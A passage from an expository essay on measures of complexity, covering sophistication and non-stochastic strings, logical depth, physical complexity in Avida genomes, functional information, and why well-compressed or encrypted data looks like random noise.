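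Any model of i bits, with i below 990,000, that contains this string has more than 2^(999,979 − i) members, so model and detail together take more than 999,979 bits. But the string has a program of only about 990,000 bits. That program stores the number of programs shorter than 990,000 bits that eventually halt. It runs all of them in parallel until that many have halted, which gives it every set it needs to find the first survivor. Descriptions that use models shorter than 990,000 bits are therefore longer than the shortest description by nearly 10,000 bits. With a tolerance of 5,000 bits, none of these models qualifies, so the string's sophistication is about 990,000 bits.

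The halting count is needed because a model has to be a complete list. A short program can start listing every string that has a program shorter than 990,000 bits, but it can't determine when the list is complete. Vereshchagin and Shen note that if models could be lists without a known end, every string would have a simple model that fits it well.

A string is non-stochastic if no simple model fits it. A model here is a set of strings, and it fits a string if picking the string out of the set takes about as many bits as the logarithm of the set's size. The randomness deficiency is how far the bit count falls short of that logarithm. For the string above and the set of all million-bit strings, it is about 10,000 bits. *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects* (Vovk, 2026) traces the idea to a talk Kolmogorov gave in Moscow in 1981, where he also asked how common such strings are.

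The string in the example belongs to an extreme kind that Vereshchagin and Shen call antistochastic. If any 10,000 of the million bits in such a string were erased, the other 990,000 plus a short hint would be enough to restore them, whereas bits erased from a record of coin flips would be lost.

### The depth threshold

Ay and colleagues' main theorem is that a string must be astronomically deep if its effective complexity exceeds a modest threshold. The threshold is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the string's Kolmogorov complexity. For a million-bit string, this is at most about 20 bits, though the constants in the theorem might raise the threshold to a few hundred.

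Above the threshold, every nearly shortest program for the string runs for more than f(C) steps, where C is the string's Kolmogorov complexity and f can be any increasing function that has a short program. For f(n), Ay and colleagues suggest a tower of exponents n levels high. Below the threshold, depth can vary widely. Most incompressible strings score just under it and are as shallow as a string can be. Ay and colleagues compare the jump in depth to a phase transition.

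The proof shows that a string with a fast program has low effective complexity. Suppose a program close to the shortest possible length prints the string within f(C) steps. Consider the set of all strings that some program of at most that length prints within that time. Describing this set takes only the length limit and the function f. The set is small enough that picking out the string takes about as many bits as the string's shortest program. The set therefore qualifies as a model, so the string's effective complexity is at most the length of the set's short description.

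The theorem requires a mild technical condition, which most strings satisfy, and a tolerance large enough to allow this model. When both hold, an effective complexity of even 1,000 bits implies a running time far longer than any physical process could run.

### Sophistication as a running time

The result of Antunes and colleagues from the previous section is more exact, because it holds in both directions. They measure a running time by the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long. On this scale, logical depth and sophistication agree up to logarithmic changes in the score and the tolerance. For a million-bit string, the margin is some multiple of about 20 bits.

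For one direction, suppose the string has a model of s bits. Because a model always produces an output, a slightly longer program can run the model on all details of a given length and find the longest time that any of them takes. So some program of about s bits runs at least as long as it takes to produce the string from the model.

For the other direction, suppose a nearly shortest program for the string has k bits and finishes no later than some program of s bits. The construction runs all programs of k bits and of s bits in parallel, lists the outputs of the k-bit programs in the order in which they finish, and adds a marker to the list whenever an s-bit program halts. There are at most 2^s markers, so about s bits are enough to identify the two markers the string lies between. The outputs between those markers are the model, and the string's place among them is the detail.

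By this result, the string in the example takes about as long to produce as the longest finite run of any 990,000-bit program. The busy beaver figures given earlier show how long that is. Bédard adds that the two measures can disagree when the computer receives outside information that helps it decide which programs halt.

### What the strings contain

All strings with high sophistication contain a lot of information about which programs halt. To see why, suppose we list every string that has a program of at most k bits, in the order the programs finish, and at least 2^j strings come after a given string x. If we cut the list into portions of 2^j strings, there are at most about 2^(k − j) full portions, and one of them contains x. The number of that portion takes only k − j bits, so a string far from the end of the list has a short model.

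A highly sophisticated string must therefore come near the end. Anyone who had such a string could run all the programs and wait for it to appear. By then, nearly all the programs that will ever halt would have halted. Counting them would give the number of halting programs to high accuracy, which is enough to solve the halting problem for shorter programs.

A string can contain this information and still have low sophistication. The first million bits of Chaitin's number Ω determine which programs of up to about a million bits halt, but these bits are incompressible, so their sophistication is as low as that of coin flips. The first million entries of Bennett's table K₀ can't have high sophistication either, because they contain no more information than about 20 bits of Ω. The string built above contains roughly the same information as the first 990,000 bits of Ω, but spread over a million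 bits.

The models have a similar problem. Vereshchagin and Shen give the example of a digitized copy of an old, scratched recording. Ideally, the best model would describe the music and the general character of the noise, with the exact scratches counted as detail. But some portion of the list of strings above is always at least about as good a model. A portion that takes i bits to describe contains almost exactly the same information as the first i bits of Ω, so the models of two different recordings can contain the same information. Vereshchagin and Shen write that this "looks like a failure", at least for anyone who wants to use such models to restore recordings.

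### Why coin flips and computation don't help

A randomized program is very unlikely to print a highly sophisticated string. According to Vereshchagin and Shen, the chance that it prints an n-bit string without a well-fitting model of at most s bits is no more than 2^(−s) times a fixed power of n. For a million-bit string and s = 1,000, the chance is below 2^(−800) even if that power is n^10. This bound applies to short programs. For a program of L bits, the bound can be larger by a factor of about 2^L, because those bits could contain information about which programs halt.

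Vereshchagin and Shen credit the explanation to Leonid Levin. Take any fixed string u, and consider all the strings that become at least d bits easier to describe once u is known. A random program is at least 2^d times as likely to print each of these strings if it is given u. Their probabilities with u add up to at most 1, so their probabilities without u add up to at most 2^(−d). If u is a long stretch of halting information, every string with a sophistication of s bits becomes about s bits easier to describe, so the probabilities of all such strings add up to at most about 2^(−s).

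The same argument applies to information about anything else, such as a particular novel. A random process is no more likely to produce the text of *Middlemarch* than to produce an equal amount of halting information. But people already have copies of *Middlemarch*, whereas nobody has more than a tiny amount of halting information.

*Algorithmic statistics revisited* (2015), an earlier survey by Vereshchagin and Shen, explains that a simple procedure can turn a stochastic string into a non-stochastic one only if the procedure runs forever on some inputs. For example, the shortest program for the string above is incompressible, so it is stochastic, and running it prints the non-stochastic string. But that program is 990,000 bits long, so coin flips would produce it with a probability of only about 2^(−990,000).

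Vovk shows that the rarity bound depends on comparing strings of a fixed length. If strings can have any length and the models are finite sets, a general-purpose computer fed random bits produces non-stochastic objects surprisingly often. As the allowed length of the model grows, their probability falls more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. This happens because a simple set can fit an object well only if the object's complexity is a number with a short description, and very large numbers often lack one. If the models are probability distributions, which can cover objects of many sizes at once, non-stochastic objects become exponentially rare again. For strings of a fixed length, such as a million bits, the bound holds with either kind of model.

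### Recognizing a maximizer

The string above would probably look like coin flips to anyone who was given it. It has no property that a 100-bit description can specify and that fewer than one string in 2^121 has, because the strings with such a property would form a small, simple set, and the construction excludes the members of all such sets. The string is about 1 percent compressible, but every program that exploits this runs for an unimaginably long time.

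Nobody could prove that the string scores high either, for the same reason nobody can prove that a string has very high Kolmogorov complexity. If a reliable proof checker of 10,000 bits accepted a proof that some string has sophistication above 20,000 bits, a slightly longer program could search for that proof and print the string. The string's sophistication would then be little more than 10,000 bits, which contradicts the proof.

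As a goal, sophistication has a different weakness from the measures on which a counter or a hash chain can score high. Its top score is hard to reach, because the string must contain about as many bits of information about the halting problem as it has in total. But a string with the top score has no particular resemblance to a book or an organism. Someone trying to maximize sophistication also couldn't check whether they had come close.

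### What a short program can reach

A short program given random bits can produce only strings of low sophistication in an ordinary amount of time. Vereshchagin and Shen show that if an incompressible program prints a string within some time limit, the string's sophistication is at most about the length of the shortest program that runs that long. If the program is d bits longer than its own shortest description, the same holds with a tolerance of about d bits.

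A program that counts to 10^100 needs perhaps a few dozen bits. Any million-bit string that an incompressible program can print in 10^100 steps therefore has a sophistication of a few dozen bits plus the logarithmic margin, or perhaps 200 bits. The program can include any amount of random data, so this estimate applies to the output of evolution simulations as well as to coin flips.

This also puts the effective complexity of the chain of a trillion hashes far below the 5,000 bits of its program. If the shortest program for the chain is close to 5,000 bits, a better model is the set of all strings that programs of that length print within, say, 10^16 steps. The description of this set doesn't mention SHA-256, so the whole hash function counts as detail.

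To score higher, someone would have to add halting information. A program could guess it by flipping 20 coins, treating the result as the first 20 bits of Ω, and using them to build a string as above. The guess would be right about one time in a million, and a wrong guess might leave the program running forever. Someone could instead work out which programs halt, but each additional bit of sophistication requires settling this for programs about one bit longer. Adding noise doesn't help, because independent random bits leave the sophistication of a string almost unchanged.

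### Other rules about what counts as a model

These limits apply when any finite set can be a model. If fewer sets are allowed, high scores can be easy to reach. Vereshchagin and Shen consider models suited to messages sent over an unreliable line. Each model consists of all strings that differ from some central string in at most a given number of places.

Suppose a program flips 500,000 coins and writes each result twice. Without restrictions, the best model is the set of strings whose bits come in equal pairs, and the score is about 120 bits. Under the restriction, no simple model can express this rule. The set of all million-bit strings still qualifies as a model, but picking the string out of it takes a million bits, twice the length of the shortest description. The only models that come close to that shortest length are centered on the string or something very similar, so the description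 of the center has to contain nearly all the coin flips.

| Million-bit string | Any finite set (bits) | Noisy copies of one string (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 100 | 100 |
| Coin flips | 100 | 100 |
| 500,000 coin flips, each written twice | 120 | About 500,000 |
| The string built by elimination | 990,000 | 990,000 |

The third string is quick to make, and nearly everything in its model is random. Counting that randomness toward the score is reasonable if the goal is to recover a message, because a message's content matters even when it looks random. But it also means that anyone can get a high score just by flipping coins and copying the results.

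The same applies to accidents of history. If a gene variant spread by chance and all living members of a species now share it, a biologist would call it a regularity of that species. But the unrestricted definition treats the variant's sequence as detail, like the contents of any repeated random block. Requiring models to include the sequence raises the species' score, but it would also raise the score of a thousand copies of any random sequence.

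Another proposal requires that a short program that always halts can compute the model from the string. This excludes many models that are about the halting problem. Antunes and colleagues report that sophistication can be much higher under this rule, and that some random experiments produce high-scoring strings with non-negligible probability. Simple random processes can therefore produce highly sophisticated strings under narrower definitions of a model, though not under the broadest one.

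## Physical complexity: information about the environment stored in genomes

Physical complexity measures how much information a sequence contains about the environment it has adapted to. Christoph Adami and Nicolas Cerf proposed it because they thought regularity means little without an environment. They note in *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences* that a string of identical symbols could stand for all of *Hamlet* if the code were complicated enough.

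In its original form, physical complexity is the length of a sequence minus the length of the shortest program that can produce it from a description of the environment. Any part of the sequence that can't be derived from that description counts as random. Nobody can carry out this calculation in general, so Adami and Cerf compare many genomes that have adapted to the same environment.

### Scoring a five-site genome

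For a population, the formula is

C = H_max − H,

where H_max is the Shannon entropy the genomes would have if every sequence were equally likely, and H is their entropy in the adapted population. DNA has four bases, so H_max is 2 bits per site. Selection removes harmful mutations, so the sites that matter stay the same across the population, while the other sites drift.

| Site | Bases in the population | Entropy (bits) | Contribution (bits) |
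|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All A | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | All G | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Half C, half T | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | All four equally common | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | All four equally common | 2 | 0 |

If the sites vary independently, the genomes have 5 bits of entropy out of a possible 10, so C is 5 bits. A single genome wouldn't be enough for this calculation, because it doesn't show how much each site varies. *Physical Complexity of Variable Length Symbolic Sequences* (2011), which extends the measure to genomes of different lengths, also needs a population to tell coding from non-coding sites.

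A genome's physical complexity depends on its environment. In *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) give the example of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes a pneumonia-like disease. They put its complexity at a little under a million base pairs in the nasal passages and close to zero almost everywhere else, because it can't survive there.

### A hundred instructions in Avida

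Adami and colleagues tested the measure on Avida, a software system in which computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each of these digital organisms has a genome made of instructions for a virtual computer. The population had 3,600 organisms on a 60 by 60 grid. Every genome had 100 instructions drawn from a set of 28, and each instruction had a 1 percent chance of changing when copied.

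The environment stayed the same throughout. It supplied numbers, and programs that performed certain computations on these numbers received more processor time, so they could replicate faster. The first organism could copy itself, but most of its genome was nonsense code.

The team measured complexity in instructions, where one fully determined instruction equals log₂ 28, or 4.81 bits. They studied one evolutionary transition closely by comparing the dominant genomes before and after it, 203 generations apart. For the earlier genome, they tried all 2,700 single changes and sampled combinations of up to eight changes, including a billion eight-change variants. They recorded the share of altered programs that replicated at least as well as the original, then extrapolated this share to changes at all 100 sites.

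The complexity rose from 49.4 to 55.0 instructions, or by about 27 bits. The extrapolation implies that fewer than one in 10⁷¹ possible genomes would have done as well as the earlier one. Counting equally fit variants but not fitter ones gives an increase of 3.0 instructions. The extrapolation starts from close relatives of one genome, so it could miss very different programs that work equally well.

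Over the whole experiment, a simpler estimate based on the frequencies at each site also rose, apart from temporary peaks around each transition.

### Selection as a Maxwell's demon

Adami and colleagues compare natural selection to a demon imagined by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, which controls a small door between two containers of gas. The demon lets fast molecules pass in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one container heats up, the other cools down, and the entropy of the gas falls. They treat mutations as random measurements of the environment and selection as the door. A helpful mutation spreads and its site becomes fixed, which lowers the population's entropy, while a mutation that damages a working part disappears with its carriers.

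There is an argument that in a large asexual population with a fixed environment and genome length, physical complexity can only increase. It starts from a population at equilibrium, in which every site in the genome varies as much as selection allows. On this argument, a mutation that destroys information can't raise fitness, because if it did, the population would not have been at equilibrium.

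That last step doesn't always hold, though complexity may usually increase, as it did in Avida. Suppose 20 instructions perform a useful computation, and a mutation creates a shortcut that needs only 8 of them and runs faster. The new program takes over and the other 12 sites are free to vary, so fitness rises while the number of fixed sites falls.

Adami and colleagues list other ways the demon can fail. When the environment changes, genes that are no longer useful decay. Sexual reproduction can let harmful mutations build up, and in a small population every organism may mutate at once. A longer genome isn't automatically more complex, because a new site without a function adds equally to H_max and H, but the new site does provide room to store more information later.

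### The ceiling and the random key

A genome of L bases can score at most 2L bits. The environment can lower this limit. If only 30 sites affect replication, the score is at most 60 bits, however long the genome is. A genome therefore reaches 2L bits only when every site affects replication in its environment and selection has fixed every site.

An environment can meet this condition without containing anything interesting. Suppose someone draws a key of 500,000 random bases, and an organism replicates slightly faster for each site where its genome matches the key. Each match helps regardless of the others, so strong enough selection eventually turns a population of random genomes into one that matches the key at every site. The population then scores a million bits, the maximum for genomes of that length. Genomes of the same length that used every base to build eyes, muscles and a digestive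 system would score no higher.

Making this environment takes only a source of random bases and a rule that counts matches. The genomes don't need to evolve, because someone could copy the key directly into them.

The key can also be regular. If organisms replicate faster the more A's they have, a population of all-A genomes also reaches maximum complexity. The formula assigns maximum complexity to any string that selection fixes, even though Adami and Cerf want regular and random strings to have none. So when Adami and colleagues write that simple environments produce only simple genomes, "simple" must mean that few sites affect fitness, not that the environment has a short description.

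Adami and Cerf acknowledge that their quantity is information in the strict sense only when averaged over the environments that could have occurred. If every possible environment rewards A's, the genome is always the same, so an observer can't use it to learn which environment it came from, and the constant key scores zero. If each environment has its own key and all keys are equally likely, the average is the full million bits, so random keys get the highest possible score.

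The stricter version also counts repeated information only once. Under the usual formula, an environment that requires two copies of the same key doubles the score, because selection fixes twice as many sites.

### Shared ancestry and linked sites

A population can also score high without having adapted to anything. In a population of 3,600 copies of one random genome, every site is the same in all the copies, so the formula gives the maximum score. The Avida experiment also started at the maximum score, because it began with a single genome.

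The same error recurs after each beneficial mutation, because the successful organism's descendants take over the population and all inherit its useless instructions along with the useful one. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. Adami and colleagues recommend waiting until the useless sites have had time to diverge. The other remedy is to change each site deliberately and see whether the organism is harmed.

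A population of 3,600 has at most 3,600 different genomes, so the entropy measured from whole genomes can't exceed log₂ 3,600, or 11.8 bits. An Avida population of that size would then score at least 469 of the possible 481 bits, whatever its organisms did. This is why researchers usually add up the entropies of individual sites, which they can estimate from far fewer genomes.

But adding up sites ignores the connections between them. Suppose sites 4 and 5 of the five-site genome have to form a matching pair, A with T or C with G, in either order. Only 4 of the 16 combinations work, so the pair should contribute 2 bits:

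| Method | Contribution of sites 4 and 5 (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies at each site | 0 | 5 |
| Frequencies of pairs | 2 | 7 |
| Changing one site at a time | 4 | 9 |

The first method misses the connection because all four bases are equally common at each site. The last method counts it twice because any single change breaks the pair, which makes both sites look fixed.

Adami and Cerf dealt with this problem for transfer RNA, a molecule that helps cells build proteins, using 32 sequences from the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. Many of the molecule's 76 bases pair up when it folds, so they counted the entropy of each pair only once and estimated a complexity of 44 bases, or 88 bits. This estimate does not correct for other correlations between sites.

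Pooling species causes a similar error. If two equally common species have completely fixed five-site genomes that differ at every site, each species scores 10 bits alone, but their pooled genomes score only 5 bits. *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* therefore recommends calculating each species' complexity separately and adding the results. The sum includes the information that diversity adds, but it double-counts any information that both species store.

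### Organisms that recognized the test

Charles Ofria, one of the researchers who built Avida, later saw digital organisms evolve a way around a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) reports that he wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates without letting them evolve faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

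Replication rates stayed level at first but then rose. The test always used the same input numbers, and organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms began to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could replicate faster afterward. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing organisms that replicated faster than their ancestors.

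An experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune had a similar flaw. They evolved simulated agents that were supposed to learn which objects were edible, but the experiment always alternated food and poison. Some agents evolved to ignore the objects entirely and reverse their response after each reward or punishment.

Physical complexity would count the code behind these tricks as long as selection preserved it, because the code contains information about the environment, including the test inputs and the order of the food. A high score can therefore reflect an experimenter's mistakes.

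The tests that Adami and colleagues used to estimate complexity also examined mutants in isolation. The results didn't affect which organisms survived, so there was no selection for responding to the tests. If the score determined survival, organisms that distorted it would have an advantage.

A hypothetical example, not taken from the literature, shows how a program can score highly even if most of its instructions are junk. An Avida program of 100 instructions uses 30 to copy itself and verify a checksum of its code, and the other 70 are random. The program stops if the checksum is wrong, so almost any single mutation is fatal. A test that changes one site at a time therefore gives it nearly the maximum score.

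### Junk sequences at a fitness peak

The same effect can occur in nature without a checksum. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) criticize measuring information by counting the sites that selection keeps from changing. Selection preserves at least 7 percent of the human genome, which by this method gives about 49 megabytes, enough for the text of some 80 books.

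Their main argument uses the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed to study how interactions between sites affect evolution. In the extreme version, changing any site alters the effect of every other site, so in practice each genome has its own random fitness. A population starts with a random genome and adopts one beneficial mutation after another until no single mutation would increase fitness.

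For a genome of 5 million bases, this takes only about 17 mutations, and the rest remains random. But any single change would now reduce fitness, so every site looks essential, and counting sites gives 10 million bits. More careful mutation tests don't help, because the mutations really are harmful. But when sites don't interact, the population always reaches the single best genome, and the count is reasonable. Real genomes lie between these extremes, so the example doesn't show how large the error is in practice.

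Peck and Waxman also object that the usual formula depends only on the organisms. When the environment changes suddenly, the genomes and their score stay nearly the same for a while, even if the information in the genomes is now useless. Peck and Waxman compare this to judging weather reports from a room without windows.

Their alternative, which they call reproductive information, includes the environment directly. It gives the shortest code words to the types of organism that would reproduce best in that environment, and measures how many bits this saves in describing an observed organism, compared with assigning the code words at random. The result is always within 4 bits of

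log₂(Ω/Q),

where Ω is the number of possible types and Q is the number at least as fit as the observed one.

The random genome in the extreme NK model scores low on this measure. It is fitter than its 15 million one-step neighbors, which are in effect a random sample of all genomes, so it should rank in about the top one in 15 million. That rank gives it 24 bits instead of 10 million. The junk in the checksum program also no longer counts, because many other fillers with a correct sum would work equally well.

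### Functional information

The formula log₂(Ω/Q) is a special case of functional information, which the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003. For a given function and required level of performance, the functional information is −log₂ F, where F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform at least that well.

Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, illustrate functional information with ten-letter messages that report a fire on a particular street, such as FIREONMAIN. If about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible messages would bring the fire department, the functional information is about 37 bits (they give 36). Longer messages don't necessarily have more functional information. A message that starts with FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST works no matter what follows, so adding letters doesn't change the fraction of messages that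 work.

Researchers can rarely test every configuration, but they can come close with short RNA molecules. *Fitness Landscapes of Functional RNAs* describes an experiment in Irene Chen's laboratory that started with nearly all 281 trillion possible 24-letter sequences and selected those that bind to the molecule GTP. Several kinds of sequence succeeded. Functional information would reach its maximum here, 48 bits, only if a single sequence worked.

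In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), Wong, Cleland, Hazen and colleagues propose a general law that a system's functional information increases when many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. They apply the law to minerals and stars as well as to life, because they count persistence as a function.

For a fixed set of configurations and one fixed function, the law is nearly true by definition. If selection improves performance, the configurations that do at least as well as the new one are a subset of those that did at least as well as the old one, so the fraction can only shrink or stay the same. Using the fraction itself also avoids the problem with the shortcut in Avida, since a faster program can't have lower functional information than a slower one, even if the faster one needs fewer instructions. The law is less trivial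 when it includes the prediction that selection will keep improving performance or that new configurations will keep appearing. But Wong and colleagues admit that it is not currently feasible to calculate functional information for most complex evolving systems, so these predictions are hard to test.

The score also depends on which function is chosen. An enzyme that is excellent at one reaction has little or no functional information for most others. *Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft Matter Systems* (2026) makes this dependence explicit for materials, where an outside user chooses the function. The score is zero if every configuration works and reaches its maximum if only one does.

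Anyone free to choose the function can give any string the maximum functional information by defining the function as being that exact string. Wong and colleagues reply that the dependence on context isn't subjective, because people can specify the function and the environment objectively. Tying function to persistence also rules out functions that someone merely declares, but it doesn't rule out the random key, because organisms that match the key leave the most descendants in that environment. Only one of the 4^500,000 possible genomes matches it completely, so its functional information is again a million bits.

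## Why efficiently encoded information looks like noise

A random key has the maximum physical complexity once selection has fixed it in a population's genomes. Most of the other measures assign almost no complexity to a string that looks random. This makes them poor measures of stored information, because the more efficiently someone encodes a text, the more the result resembles coin flips.

### What a good code removes

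Suppose a source produces A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each, with each letter independent of the others. Writing every letter with two bits would waste space. Writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 takes 1.75 bits per letter on average. This equals the source's entropy, so no code can have a lower average.

The encoded stream has the same statistics as flips of a fair coin. The first bit of a codeword is 0 if the letter is A, which happens half the time. If the letter isn't A, the next bit is 0 for B, which again happens half the time. If it isn't B either, the last bit separates C from D, which are equally likely. Every bit is therefore 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever came before it, so the stream looks like noise to anyone who doesn't have the code to recover the letters.

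A message encoded with an ideal code looks like noise because it contains no pattern. If a pattern remained, someone could use it to predict some of the bits and store the message in less space, so the code would not be ideal.

Codes with a fixed output length fall slightly short of this. Hayashi's *Second order asymptotics in fixed-length source coding and intrinsic randomness* shows that whether well-compressed data count as uniformly random depends on how strictly one compares them with random bits. For example, a million flips of a coin that lands heads 11 percent of the time contain about 500,000 bits of information. By Hayashi's formulas, a fixed-length code that fails for 1 percent of such records needs about 2,200 extra bits, to leave room for less typical records. If the code numbers the records from most to least probable, a typical file starts with around 2,200 zeros. These zeros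 are easy to notice, but the extra bits' share of the file approaches zero as the records get longer.

### The most informative light

Lachmann, Newman and Moore extend this argument from bits to light in *The Physical Limits of Communication*. They ask how much information a sender can transmit with a given amount of energy.

They start with a long tube with perfectly reflecting walls. The sender can put the light in the tube into any physically possible state, each of which stands for one message, and then hands the whole tube to the receiver. The average information in a tube is the Shannon entropy of the message probabilities. With no limit on energy, it would be best to make all messages equally likely. With a fixed average energy, costly messages have to be rarer, and the best probabilities are

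pᵢ ∝ e^(−Eᵢ/T),

where pᵢ is the probability of message i, Eᵢ is its energy, and the energy budget determines the constant T. Physicists know this formula from thermodynamics, where T is the temperature in units of energy. It appears here because Shannon's formula for information is also the formula for thermodynamic entropy.

The light consists of photons spread over many modes, or patterns of vibration. In a mode whose photons have energy ε, each additional photon multiplies the probability by e^(−ε/T). The average number of photons in the mode is therefore

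n = 1/(e^(ε/T) − 1),

which is the Bose–Einstein distribution. A mode with ε equal to T holds 0.58 photons on average, and one with ε five times as large holds 0.007.

Lachmann and colleagues then open one end of the tube and let the light travel to a distant receiver. The number of modes that reach the receiver grows as the square of the photon energy ε. Each photon contributes energy ε, so the energy received at each ε is proportional to ε³/(e^(ε/T) − 1). This is the spectrum of a black body, an object that absorbs all light falling on it and glows only because it is warm. No light from a tube of this size can carry more information for the same energy. If it could, reversing time would trap it in the tube and give a set of states with more information than the maximum.

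For one watt of power and a transmitter and receiver of one square meter each, one meter apart, the limit is 1.61 × 10²¹ bits per second. The same formulas give the light an apparent temperature of about 86 kelvins, or −187 °C. These figures are rough because the derivation assumes that the antennas are small compared with the distance between them, which is not the case here. The rate is proportional to the transmitted power raised to the exponent 3/4, so sixteen times the power gives eight times the rate.

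To reach this rate, the receiver has to measure each photon's direction as well as its energy, arrival time and polarization. Most receivers can't measure direction. Photons with the same energy but different directions then no longer stand for different messages, and the number of usable modes stops growing with ε². The best spectrum becomes

ε/(e^(ε/T) − 1),

which is what a black body would emit in a world with one spatial dimension. Toward low energies it levels off, while the ordinary spectrum falls to zero. With one watt, the limit is now 2.03 × 10¹⁷ bits per second, about 8,000 times lower, and the apparent temperature is about a million kelvins because the same energy has far fewer modes to fill.

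The one-dimensional spectrum is also best for a broadcast, where the sender doesn't know the receiver's location or size. Lachmann and colleagues note that this spectrum is easy to distinguish from the ordinary blackbody spectrum, so the most efficient broadcast would not look like the glow of a warm object. They call their argument a thought experiment because it sets an upper limit without showing how to reach it.

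### Would the message pass for a star?

Hippke and Forgan (2017), in *Interstellar Communication. III. Optimal Frequency to Maximize Data Rate*, object that even an ordinary black-body spectrum would look unusual in the sky, because elements in a star's atmosphere absorb particular wavelengths and leave dark lines in its spectrum.

Their evidence comes from *Black-Body Stars*, in which Suzuki and Fukugita (2017) searched 798,593 starlike objects (Hippke and Forgan misprint the number as 789,593). A black-body curve fitted 465 of them well, but only 22 of those had no visible absorption lines. Five of the 22 failed to match the curve in ultraviolet or infrared light, which left 17.

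Hippke and Forgan conclude that a perfect black body would be extraordinary evidence of technology unless it was a black hole or a very young star. This seems too strong, because Suzuki and Fukugita suggest that all 17 could be white dwarfs with helium atmospheres at around 10,000 kelvins, too cool for helium to produce visible spectral lines. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (Hippke, 2019) includes such white dwarfs among the natural exceptions.

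Gas between the stars also changes the best spectrum. Hydrogen absorbs nearly all light at wavelengths just below 91.2 nanometers, so an efficient sender would put no energy there. The spectrum would then have a gap with sharp edges, whereas a natural source's spectrum would fade gradually.

Using a wide spectrum may not be worth the trouble. Hippke and Forgan estimate that a narrow-band laser already offers about 10¹⁰ combinations of wavelength and arrival time. Information grows only logarithmically with the number of combinations unless the receiver collects several orders of magnitude more than 10¹⁰ photons, and a source that bright would stand out in the sky anyway.

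The optimum changes most when nearly all the photons miss the receiver. At a wavelength of 1 nanometer and the distance of the nearest star, antennas of one square meter would deliver about 6 photons in every 10¹⁶. The share that arrives grows with the square of the frequency, because higher frequencies make tighter beams. Giovannetti, Guha and colleagues calculated the best use of energy under these conditions in *Classical capacity of the lossy bosonic channel* and found that it favors high frequencies. According to Hippke, the best spectrum rises up to the highest frequency available and has no energy below about a tenth of that frequency. *Capacities of linear quantum optical systems* (2012) confirms that the black-body form is still optimal at close range, where many separate beams fit between the antennas.

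One part of the original argument still holds. Giovannetti and colleagues show that losses change how much energy should go into each frequency, but the best signal at each frequency is still thermal, like light from a warm object, when averaged over all messages. An observer might recognize an artificial source by its overall spectrum, but would find no pattern that helped to read the signal, because any such pattern would mean that the sender had wasted some capacity.

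Senders who want strangers to notice them must therefore give up some efficiency. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) says that most proposals concentrate a signal's energy in a very short pulse or a very narrow band of frequencies, because natural sources can't do this. A message can also have a layout that strangers can discover. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes how researchers simulated receiving the Arecibo message, a simple picture that astronomers broadcast in 1974, without prior knowledge of it. They inferred that the string of bits was a two-dimensional image.

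### A library stored as noise

Measures that discount randomness assign no complexity to an ideally compressed library. The excess entropy, statistical complexity and LMC score of its bits are all zero, and the bits fall in the same corner of the complexity–entropy plane as white noise. Encryption has the same effect on any score estimated from the file without the key.

Anyone trying to raise a score that peaks between order and randomness would have a reason to store information inefficiently. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* offers money for compressing a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia, and a new entry must total less than 109,685,197 bytes. Someone maximizing the score would instead keep the text at its original size, about nine times as large. Replacing an encrypted archive with random bits would not lower their score either.

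A deliberately wasteful format can also raise the excess entropy without adding any information to the library. Writing each 1,000-bit block of the compressed library twice in a row would raise it from zero to about 510 bits, because at a typical point the reader has already seen about 500 of the bits that come next. Longer blocks would raise it further.

Ordinary software has less effect on the exact versions of logical depth and effective complexity. A fast compressor can't turn a deep text into a shallow file, because the equally fast decompressor would then turn a shallow file into a deep text, which the slow growth law rules out. Effective complexity changes by at most roughly the length of the compressor, or of the cipher and its key. But a deep text compressed almost to its shortest program is incompressible, so it scores low on both measures.

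Files that look equally random can also have very different Kolmogorov complexities. The table compares four files of a million bits each, assuming that ideal compression shrinks English to a quarter of its size. The cipher and the pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random key into a long string, are each assumed to need a 256-bit key and a program of a few thousand bits.

| File | Kolmogorov complexity (bits) | What the key or decoder provides |
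|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | About 1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Four million bits of English, ideally compressed | About 1,000,000 | The text |
| A million bits of English, encrypted | About 255,000 | The text |
| Pseudorandom output | About 5,000 | A way to reproduce the file |

To an observer with limited computing time and no key or decoder, all four look like fair coin flips. An observer with unlimited time could distinguish the encrypted text and the pseudorandom output from coin flips by trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys. A good cipher has no known attack that is much faster, although nobody has proved that such an attack is impossible.

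Kolmogorov complexity wouldn't identify the valuable files even if someone could compute it. The compressed English has the same complexity as the coin flips. The encrypted English falls between the coin flips and the pseudorandom output, and neither of those contains anything to read.

### Scoring the message with its decoder

One reply is that a compressed library is incomplete without its decoder, so the score should cover both. Joining the two files and scoring the result doesn't help much, because the message still looks random and only the decoder's own code adds to the score. Running the decoder and scoring its output works better. A compressed library then scores as high as the original text, as does an encrypted one if the key comes with it, so storing the text inefficiently no longer raises the score.

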